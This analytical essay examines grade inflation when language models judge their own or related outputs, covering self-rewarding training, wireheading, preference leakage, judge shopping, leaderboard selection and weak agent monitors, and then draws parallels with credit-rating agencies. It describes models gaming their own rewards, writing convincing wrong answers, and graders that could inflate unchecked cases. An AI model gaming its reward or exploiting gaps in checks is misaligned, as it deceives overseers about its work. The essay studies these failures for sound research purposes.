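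A frozen judge becomes out of date as the graded model starts to produce answers unlike those the judge learned from. This is the usual reason for updating the judge too, and those updates begin to tie it to the model it grades. If one network both answers and judges, every update to its answers can also change its judgments. The network isn't rewarded for generous grades, but its grading errors can feed into the next round of training.

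The tie is tightest when the grade is itself the reward.

### How outside checks limit inflation

Suppose a grader adds a constant, *b*, to every score. Someone checks a random share, *f*, of its grades against outside labels, such as human marks or test results, and training penalises the square of any error found. Training also gives the grader a reward of λ for each extra point it awards. Leaving aside random errors, which *b* doesn't affect, training minimises

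*f* · *b*² − λ*b*.

The slope of this expression is 2*fb* − λ, which is zero when

*b* = λ/(2*f*).

Let λ be 0.2 on a ten-point scale. If outside labels cover a tenth of the grades, the grader inflates by one point. If they cover a twentieth, it inflates by two, so halving the checks doubles the inflation. Doubling the penalty for each error would cancel that increase. With no checks, more inflation always benefits the grader, and only the top of the scale limits it.

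The shape of the penalty matters too. A squared penalty is tiny for small errors, so any reward for high grades produces some inflation. If the penalty were proportional to the size of the error, the grader would give honest grades as long as *f* was greater than λ, then switch to the highest grade once *f* was smaller. The ratings game of Bolton and colleagues has the same kind of sudden switch.

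The formula assumes that the grader treats checked and unchecked cases alike. A grader that could tell them apart could grade the checked cases accurately and inflate its grades on the unchecked ones without limit.

### Rankings and pass marks

Whether inflation does any harm depends on how people use the scores. Suppose three models need a score of 7 for release.

| Model | True score | All scores inflated by 1 | Only C's score inflated by 1 |
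|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| B | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| C | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are ranked from best to worst, and none of them should pass. If the grader adds a point to every score, the order stays the same, so a developer who only wants the best model still picks A. But A and B now pass. If only C is connected to the grader and only its score gets the extra point, the worst model ranks first.

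Many training methods learn from pairs of answers and use only which one scored higher, so inflating both scores by a constant *b* makes no difference. If the inflation is uneven, training will reinforce whatever the judge overrates.

### Self-rewarding language models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early attempt to make a model its own judge, used pairs in this way. The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They kept a judging example only if its scores agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5, and the next version learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

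Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. The model also agreed with human rankings on more answer pairs, up from 78.7% to 81.7%, although it got no further judging examples. This is evidence against the idea that training a grader on its own grades must corrupt it.

There were also signs that scores were inflated unevenly. The average answer more than doubled in length between the first version of the model and the third, and language-model judges are known to favour long answers. The model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds and left open whether their models could learn to exploit the judge.

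The improvement in judging may not last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tracked a self-rewarding model over four rounds. The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, fell to 60.2%, and ended at 61.5%.

### When bad grades damage the judge

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separated the harm done by bad grades from the harm done by updating the judge. Llama-3.1-8B answered safety questions, labelled its own answers and trained on the labels. In the first round only, the researchers altered some labels to control how often the labels agreed with GPT-5's. They then continued training from the same point twice, once with the current model judging each new round and once with a copy of the original model judging. The table shows how much further the share of answers GPT-5 accepted fell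 over the next two rounds.

| First-round labels agreeing with GPT-5 | Further fall, judge updated (points) | Further fall, judge frozen (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 1.6 | 0.1 or less |
| 76.3% | 7.2 | 0.1 or less |
| 72.1% | 12.8 | 0.1 |
| 67.8% | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| 17.0% | 48.8 | 6.0 |

The two branches differed only in the judge, so this is strong evidence that updating the judge multiplies an early error. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the shared parameters. Bad labels change those parameters in a way that makes the model a worse judge, so the next round's labels are even worse. This explanation doesn't involve any reward for generous grading. When the labels are good, the same link can improve both the model's judging and the work it judges.

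When no labels were altered, self-rewarding improved three of the four models Zhu and colleagues tested. The share of acceptable answers from the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. At the start, that model's verdicts had agreed with GPT-5's only 71.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They prevented most of the collapse without a second model by weakening the part of each update that would have changed the model's verdicts on 16 fixed test answers. With this change, Llama-3.2-3B finished at 84.4%.

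### More convincing wrong answers

The clearest case of inflation comes from school mathematics. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer problems, judge its answers without an answer key, and train on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

When Zhou used correct answers as the reward and kept everything else the same, the judge's pass rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points. So the inflation came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from the training method alone.

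This can happen without the judge becoming more lenient. An unchanged copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model wrote before training and 89% of those it wrote afterwards. The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers, as one would expect from models that share errors. Requiring approval from all three of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still let through 55% of the wrong answers.

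Qwen's accuracy was so low because Zhou had suppressed its step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 84% and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 points. The gap was smaller because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, which limits the gap to the share of answers that are wrong. This may also be why a frozen judge did so well for Zhu and colleagues, whose model already gave acceptable answers about 90% of the time.

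Grades didn't always inflate, even where there was room for them to. Gemma-3-12B went through the same procedure five times with different random seeds, and its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs but not in the other two.

### Wireheading

Wireheading means raising the reward signal by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored food. A model that outputs its own reward can wirehead just by outputting a high number.

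Africa and Ting also tested single-digit arithmetic and the classification of film reviews as positive or negative. When models were rewarded with their own grades, grade inflation on the reviews was about 0.20, far less than on summaries. On arithmetic, Mistral-7B inflated its grades but got 75% of the answers right, so a model can wirehead and still do the task.

The formula helps explain why the models still overrated their summaries when the grade had no effect on the reward. Both λ and *f* were zero in that condition, so training neither rewarded high grades nor corrected them, and the models' existing overconfidence remained. The models had little or no overconfidence on arithmetic and film reviews to begin with, so removing the grade's effect on the reward was enough to avoid the problem.

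A model can also control its reward without writing a grade. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. This works at first because the most common answer is often correct. On two of the three training sets, the model roughly doubled its original accuracy on new problems and did about as well as a model trained with an answer key.

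On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the model's reward rose sharply. The model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. When all 32 answers are identical, they all match the majority and earn the full reward. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

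### Preference leakage

Training can also bias a ranking when the judge's own parameters never change. Developers often train a new model on text written by an older one, and may then use the older model or a relative of it as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges tend to favour models trained on data that they or their relatives generated. The judge has no stake in the result, but its preference can still distort the ranking because only some of the graded models share its habits.

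"Preference Leakage: A Contamination Problem in LLM-as-a-judge" describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a smaller "student" model was trained on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the students against one another. The preference leakage score measures how much a pair of judges favor their own students. If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that same student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two. The score is the average of this excess and the equivalent excess for Gemini and its own student.

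With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o–Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama–Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o–Llama. A larger Qwen student showed the same pattern. Both pairs with a large effect included Gemini, so its preferences may account for much of the effect.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. They did this only for GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the largest effect, so other pairs might give much lower figures.

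| Source of the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but a different series | 2.8% |

Some of the effect within families may be unrelated to the training data, since Awuni and colleagues found a family preference in a fixed panel of judges.

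Students picked up far more of the judge's taste by copying its whole answers than by learning from its choices. When GPT-4o and Gemini only chose the better of two answers for their students to learn from, the score was 5.2%. The judges did about as well as chance at recognising their own students' work, yet a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges seem to have responded to familiar style without identifying its source.

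Students may inherit values as well as style from their teachers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students consistently picked up their teachers' value preferences, even from answers to ordinary tasks. A judge that shared those values could reward them too.

Calibration reduces preference leakage but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues used a separate set of examples to correct GPT-4's bias towards its students on comparisons that people had already labelled. Before the correction, GPT-4's rate of errors in the students' favour was 17.8 points higher than its rate of errors against them. Afterwards, the gap was 7.3 points.

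### What kept self-grading honest

Self-grading has worked well in several other projects. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned nearly as much from judging itself as from much larger outside judges. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) updated a separate reward model alongside the model it scored, without new human labels, and both improved. The reward model learned from comparing the other model's answers before and after each update, so its training did not reward it for giving high scores.

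Keeping the source of the grades constant also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues took their majority answers from the original model instead of the one being trained, training remained stable and accuracy was similar. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reduced collapse by separating the reward from the current model.

A few outside labels can be very useful even if the model never trains on them. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the problems, with answers, and used them to decide when to stop training, which preserved nearly all of the gain. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. This required no answer key, because the model could pick those problems by how strongly its own answers agreed.

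Other developers build the outside information into training. *URPO* (2025) uses one model to answer and to judge, but trains its judging on existing preference data and mixes in tasks with checkable answers. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trains a model to predict an outside judge's score for its answer, and includes a stage that corrects only the prediction. The model is rewarded for predicting the score accurately, which removes the incentive to report a high one.

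*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. Such a model can learn to insert praise for its own prediction, which raises the judge's score without making the prediction better. The developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't influence.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier for mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough, and added a second check on the faults the verifier reported. That check mainly guards against invented faults, which lower grades rather than inflate them, but it shows that developers can train a grader against both kinds of error.

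Changing how the judge works can help as much as changing its training. When Zhou told the judge to work out each problem again before judging, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. For the training reward, Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself. On harder programming problems, having to commit to its own solution first made the smallest judge slightly more likely to inflate grades, because that solution was usually wrong.

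Outside labels help only if they represent the cases nobody checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers tuned on 15 labelled directories until it agreed exactly with people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 code repositories, agreement was 51.9%. Accurate grades don't guarantee better training either. In *S3Gym* (2026), agents that scored their own actions more accurately didn't reliably improve more by the next test.

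## Whether honest graders can still produce inflated grades

Published grades can be too high even when every grader is honest and has no tie to what it grades. If a house seller gets five honest appraisals and shows buyers only the highest, buyers who trust that figure will usually pay too much. The inflation comes from the seller's choice of which appraisal to show.

### Honest agencies and a selective issuer

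Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled this kind of rating shopping in the bond market. Two agencies each produce a rating equal to the asset's true value plus a random error that averages zero. The issuer buys a private "shadow rating" from one agency and then decides whether to buy another from the other. It can publish both ratings, one or neither. Every investor takes the published ratings at face value.

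An issuer can lose revenue by hiding a rating, because investors dislike risk and pay more when two ratings confirm an asset's value. In the paper's numerical example, the asset pays 10 on average, the issuer has 2.5 units to sell, and publishing a rating costs 0.3. Suppose the ratings' errors have a standard deviation of 1. If both ratings are 10, publishing the second raises revenue by about 0.5, so the issuer publishes it. If they are 11 and 9, publishing the 9 would lower revenue by about 0.3, so the issuer would hide it even if publication were free.

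Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset complex when its ratings have large random errors. Two agencies will give a simple bond nearly the same rating, so the issuer gains little by choosing between them. As assets become more complex, the ratings move further apart and the published ones become more inflated. Eventually the ratings become so unreliable that issuers stop buying them, and the bias disappears. Before that point, an issuer may design a more complex asset to get a wider choice of ratings.

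Adding agencies makes the bias worse or leaves it unchanged. Lo also found that competition can do harm, but in Lo's model the harm comes from agencies lying more often. Here the agencies remain honest, and the issuer just has more ratings to choose from.

The model could explain why issuer-pays ratings seemed to work for about 30 years before inflation became a major concern. Sales of one complex security, a bundle of other loan-backed securities, grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Investors whose experience came from simpler bonds had little reason to expect a bias. Agencies may also have inflated ratings themselves. Skreta and Veldkamp argue in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, that shopping and conflicts of interest can each bias ratings alone, so fixing only one is unlikely to be enough.

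### How far the best grade overstates quality

Suppose the graders' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With two grades, the higher one exceeds their average by half the gap between them. That gap averages 2σ/√π, so the higher grade is too high by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. (The figure in the 2009 working paper, σ/π, is too small.) The excess grows with the number of grades.

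| Honest grades obtained | Average error of the highest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |

If repeated grades have a standard deviation of 4 points on a 100-point scale, publishing the best of five adds nearly 5 points on average. The first few extra grades add the most, so going from one grade to three raises the published grade more than going from three to ten.

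A shopper gains less from choosing among graders that make similar mistakes. If the graders' errors have a correlation of *r*, each error has a part that all the graders share and a part of its own. The shared part shifts every grade equally, so the shopper can't exploit it by choosing among them. The individual part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − *r*), so the figures in the table shrink by a factor of √(1 − *r*).

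Correlation among judges reduces the inflation from picking the highest grade, but it also makes an honest average of their grades less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading AI judges. At that correlation, the highest of three grades is too high by an average of 0.56σ, compared with 0.85σ for independent judges, where σ is the standard deviation of a single judge's error. The average of the three grades has a typical error of 0.84σ, compared with 0.58σ for independent judges.

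The contrast is larger in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine judges from seven model families answered questions about how one sentence relates to another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. As a voting panel, they provided about as much information as two independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. With the same correlation, a shopper choosing the highest of nine grades would gain as much as one choosing the highest of five independent grades. But both studies measured errors on single questions, and errors in a model's overall score could be more or less correlated.

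Some weaknesses are common to most judges. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs of answers in which the worse answer looked better, and 72% of the judges did worse than chance.

### Choosing the judge after seeing the results

Switching judges costs little, so a developer can shop for a favorable one far more easily than a bond issuer can shop for a rating agency. Several studies from 2026 measured how much the choice of judge can change a grade, but none documented a developer shopping for one.

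*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the same questions and then judge all five sets of answers. It used the general questions in MT-Bench and the simulated mental-health support sessions in MindEval.

| Judge | Top model on MT-Bench | Top model on MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B (tie) | GPT-5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
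| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

On MT-Bench, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could each have chosen a judge that ranked that company's model first. Claude led by only 0.08 points out of 10 under the Llama judge, which is within the margin of error, but GPT-5.2 led by 0.47 when it was the judge. The Qwen model tied for first when it was the judge, although the five judges together ranked it last. In repeated samples, one randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model 51% of the time on MT-Bench and 20% on MindEval. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues suggest that MindEval's specialised scoring rules may leave less room for a judge's stylistic preferences.

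Shopping for a favorable judge is most useful when the competing models are close. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared ten models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A Gemini judge and two Claude Sonnet judges agreed on the broad order, but Gemini ranked 18–29% of model pairs the opposite way from the Sonnet judges. A length limit cut off some answers, which may have affected those figures. Ayyagari also listed 15 head-to-head results expected from the models' generations and public standings. The main judge reproduced 12 of them on every run, but only 8 held up under every judge.

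A developer can also keep the same judge and change its instructions. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini under eight sets of instructions. A score of 50 means the two models were equal. GPT-4.1 mini scored between 53.0 and 53.9 when the judge reasoned before its verdict, and between 49.4 and 49.9 when it gave only a verdict. A developer could therefore report a narrow win or a near tie from the same answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the score fell by about 4 points.

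Even repeating the same test gives a developer several scores to choose from. Yorke ran the standard instructions three times with GPT-4.1 mini and got scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Those runs would have placed the model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 on a larger leaderboard. A developer who published only the best run would gain four places without changing the model or the test.

Measuring a judge's accuracy may not show whether someone chose it for leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten judges on 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answers supplied. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their errors that favoured the graded model, by passing a wrong answer, differed by up to 56 percentage points between judges. If two judges that far apart each made errors on 3.5% of answers,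 the more lenient one would report a pass rate about 4 points higher. That difference is small for a model scoring 40 points above the pass mark, but it could decide a close case.

When developers test agents, they also choose the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results, although the 0.15 figure is very uncertain.

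### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A developer can also select a favorable grade by testing several versions of a model and publishing the score of only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, the public-vote leaderboard now run by Arena. The data covered 243 models from 42 developers and 2 million contests between models. The researchers sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 and counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when the leaderboard for image tasks was included. Developers could release the version they preferred and keep the other scores private. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the leaderboard.

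Singh and colleagues then entered two copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but reporting the higher of two noisy scores still inflates the published score. LMArena also said any developer could test private versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

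LMArena calculated that a developer could gain about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena called the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary. That choice matters because the expected best of several scores rises with their spread. The three estimates imply standard deviations of roughly 5, 65 and 27 points, respectively.

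A wide spread in scores can partly reflect real differences in quality, so not all of the gain is necessarily inflation. Let τ be the standard deviation of the versions' true quality and *s* the standard deviation of the voting noise. The total spread is √(τ² + *s*²), and luck accounts for *s*²/(τ² + *s*²) of the winner's lead over the average. If τ is 25 and *s* is 10, the best of 20 versions will score about 50 points above the average. About 7 of those points are luck, and the other 43 reflect voters' real preference for that version. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is useful, and that argument is reasonable for the part of the gain that reflects real quality.

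However, voters' preference may not carry over to the product people get. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard and changed its policy.

Private tests also give developers training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In one experiment, raising the Arena share of a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

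In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had privately tested more than ten models at once, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applies a similar label to any model that was first tested anonymously, until it has "enough fresh votes". Singh and colleagues had recommended requiring developers to publish every score, but the rules still let them test several versions privately without doing so. If a model is listed before its public launch, the developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

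New votes reduce the part of a score that came from luck. If a model got a lucky 11-point boost from its first 3,000 votes on Arena, adding 2,000 new votes would cut the boost to about 7 points, and it would keep shrinking as votes arrived. But more votes would not remove an advantage gained by tailoring the model to Arena's voters.

### Choosing a monitor that misses more

Selection can also favour a weak grader when luck plays no part. Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions, 100 of them bad, and a product team tries two monitors.

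| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 200 | 50 |
| Bad actions caught | 80 | 30 |
| False alarms | 120 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 40% | 60% |
| Bad actions missed | 20 | 70 |

A team that wants few, precise alarms will choose monitor B. It will then miss 70 bad actions instead of 20, and its agents will look safer because the monitor reports 50 alarms instead of 200. This happens even though neither monitor is dishonest or has ever been rewarded for staying silent.

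Choosing monitor B could be reasonable if reviewing alarms is expensive and the bad actions are minor. Monitor A requires 150 more reviews and catches 50 more bad actions, so it is better if a missed bad action does more harm than three reviews cost. The team may weigh this differently because other people bear much of the harm. If the team bears only a tenth of it, it will prefer B until a missed action does as much harm as 30 reviews cost.

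A well-meaning team could make the same mistake because it sees only the alarms. When it investigates them, it finds that B's alarms are right more often. Nobody sees the 70 bad actions that B missed unless someone already knows which actions were bad. Repeating the test on new actions won't correct this the way new votes correct a lucky score, because B really does catch less.

### When users can allow for selection

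Users who know that a seller has several ratings can pressure the seller to publish them. If they see only one of two ratings, they can assume that the other is bad. A seller whose hidden rating is better than they assume then gains by publishing it. That makes users think even less of the ratings that remain hidden, so more sellers publish theirs. Skreta and Veldkamp expect this process to force issuers to disclose every rating if investors are fully informed.

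This pressure weakens when users don't know whether a hidden rating exists. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models investors who understand the incentive to shop but can't see which agencies a seller has contacted. A seller with a bad second rating can pass for one that bought only one. Investors lower their prices to allow for this, but they can't tell which ratings to discount. If half of sellers buy one rating and the other half publish the better of two, published ratings will be too high by 0.28σ on average. An investor who subtracts that amount from every rating will undervalue the sellers that bought one and still overvalue those that bought two.

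Buyers of company bonds seem to allow for inflated ratings to some extent. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tend to favour the issuing company, especially when a bond has only one rating. Issuers often delay less favourable ratings until after the sale. Bonds with inflated ratings are more likely to default, but investors demand higher interest on them. Investors can compare how different agencies have rated the same company's other bonds.

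How much to discount a published AI score depends on which scores the developer chose from. If five independent judges graded one model and the developer published the highest score, 80, a reader who knows that the standard deviation of the judges' errors is 4 can reduce it to about 75. To make this correction, the reader also needs to know how many judges the developer tried and how correlated their errors were.

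For choosing between versions of a model, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends combining each score with prior knowledge of such versions and of the test's accuracy. In the example with 20 versions, suppose the average version scores 1200 and the winner scores 1250. A reader who knew the spread of true quality and the amount of noise would lower the winner's score to about 1243. If the versions' errors are independent, this correction doesn't depend on the number of versions, but it requires knowing how good such versions usually are.

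Readers of AI rankings often lack these facts. Arena's *FAQ* explains that unreleased models compete under code names and that the number of versions varies by developer. The public leaderboard adds the released model's score under its official name. Singh and colleagues had to estimate the number of private versions from contests they collected on the site. When a developer tries several judges internally, outsiders have no contests from which to estimate how many it tried.

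Users of the monitor have even less information. They may know that the product team prefers a monitor that raises few alarms, but they can't tell from the log how many bad actions it missed. A log with 50 alarms, 30 of them correct, could come from a system that took 30 bad actions or from one that took 100.

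## Whether reputation has kept paid graders honest

S&P's company bond ratings rose after issuers started paying for them, which shouldn't happen if fear for its reputation is enough to keep a rating agency honest. In July 1974, S&P stopped charging investors for these ratings and began charging issuers, as Moody's had done four years earlier. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. They found that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category after the switch, which brought them level with Moody's.

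The only bonds that benefited were those likely to bring S&P higher fees and those whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Issuers may also share more information with an agency once they are its clients, but that would explain the pattern only if most of the good news came from the most valuable clients.

The rating inflation was modest. It lowered the interest on an average bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Reputation may have kept the inflation from growing, but it didn't prevent it even for ordinary company bonds, where investors could check a rating against the company's accounts and the other agency's opinion.

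### Competition from Fitch

Lawmakers and regulators hoped for years that more competition would improve ratings. The growth of Fitch, a small agency until new managers recapitalised it in 1989, made it possible to test this. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport.

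Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in the industries where Fitch gained more market share. They allowed for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year. In the industries where Fitch gained more, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became a poorer guide to bond yields.

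S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade (below BBB−) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures come from one version of the analysis. The rise in the ratings themselves was small. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, put it at 0.19 of a notch (one step on the scale, such as BBB to BBB+) for S&P when Fitch's share rose by one standard deviation. Investors could correct for a small, uniform rise, but not for ratings that had become worse at separating safe companies from risky ones.

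Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch had grown in industries where companies were becoming harder to judge. Companies' accounts predicted default as well as ever in the industries where Fitch had a large share, and Fitch's growth didn't follow an industry's borrowing or profits. The individual bonds Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from S&P and Moody's, so Fitch wasn't picking out the strongest companies either.

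Vu and colleagues recount that Bae and colleagues challenged this result in 2015. Using similar data, they found that the effect disappeared once they allowed for unmeasured industry differences and left out regulated companies. In 2019, however, Bae and colleagues found that in Canada the smaller agency DBRS gave more favourable and less informative ratings as S&P gained market share. For ratings of insurance companies, Doherty and colleagues found that competition led S&P to invest in quality. The American evidence on company bonds is therefore disputed, but it gives little support to the idea that a new rival makes agencies more careful.

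### Complex securities and valuable clients

Rating agencies can inflate their ratings of complex securities more easily, because few outsiders can check the work. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, cite two studies of inflated ratings in this market. Griffin and Tang found that an agency adjusted its own model's results upwards for complex securities. Efing and Hau found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers who brought them more business.

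An upward adjustment can be honest if the model has left out something favourable. Griffin and colleagues rejected that explanation in a later paper because both Moody's and S&P made deliberate adjustments when they faced competition. Cornaggia and colleagues, also cited by Vu and colleagues, compared Moody's ratings across kinds of bond. They found that ratings were most inflated in structured finance (securities built from pools of loans), which brought in a growing share of Moody's revenue.

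*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities. If reputation worked as its defenders describe, the agencies should also have lost a good deal of business. Moody's total revenue was $2.26 billion in 2007, according to Becker and Milbourn. In 2015 it took in $2.3 billion from ratings and another $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. Moody's might have grown faster with a better record, but the damage to its reputation did no lasting harm to its sales. Those other services can create another conflict of interest, since an agency may hope to sell them to the companies it rates.

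### Government bonds

The best evidence that competition can restrain rating inflation comes from government bonds, but it is mixed. Vu and colleagues studied the ratings that S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS gave 132 countries between 2000 and 2016. When Fitch's share of a region's ratings rose by one standard deviation, Moody's later ratings were 1.6 notches higher on average and S&P's were one notch higher. The effect was stronger where governments paid for their ratings.

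The growth of DBRS had the opposite effect, making the three larger agencies stricter even though DBRS's own ratings were 0.3 notches higher than theirs. S&P became stricter even with governments that weren't paying it, as one would expect if it was trying to keep investors' trust. Vu and colleagues suggest that the large agencies saw Fitch as a rival worth matching but preferred to undermine the credibility of DBRS, the newcomer. DBRS had unusual influence for its size. At one point it was the only one of the four to rate Portugal investment grade, which kept Portuguese bonds eligible for the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme.

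The agencies also became less inclined to give generous ratings in response to competition after the United States and Europe tightened regulation from 2010. In recessions, Moody's and Fitch became more conservative and S&P inflated its ratings less. Reputation seems to have more effect when people outside the agency are already looking for mistakes.

### Private ratings for life insurers

US life insurers provide a current test. They own about 30% of US corporate bonds, and for each bond they must hold capital, which is their own money that can absorb losses. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulation, bases the amount on the bond's rating. In 2021 it went from six rating categories to 20, which changed how much capital insurers need as a share of a bond's value.

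| Rating | Capital required before the reform | Capital required after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| A− | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| BBB | 1.26% | about 1.5% |
| BB+ | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB− | 4.46% | 6.02% |

An insurer can satisfy the rule with a private letter rating, which the agency shows only to the issuer or a few investors. A private rating counts as much as a public one. If a $100 million bond would get a public BB+ but an agency privately rates it BBB, the insurer needs about $1.65 million less capital.

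Private ratings covered about 5% of life insurers' bonds at the end of 2020 and 10.4% four years later. Most of these ratings come from KBRA, Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones rather than the three largest agencies. Institutional Investor, citing the International Monetary Fund, reports that specialised firms rated about 2,000 private securities in 2019 and 7,000 in 2023, while the three largest agencies stayed at about 1,000.

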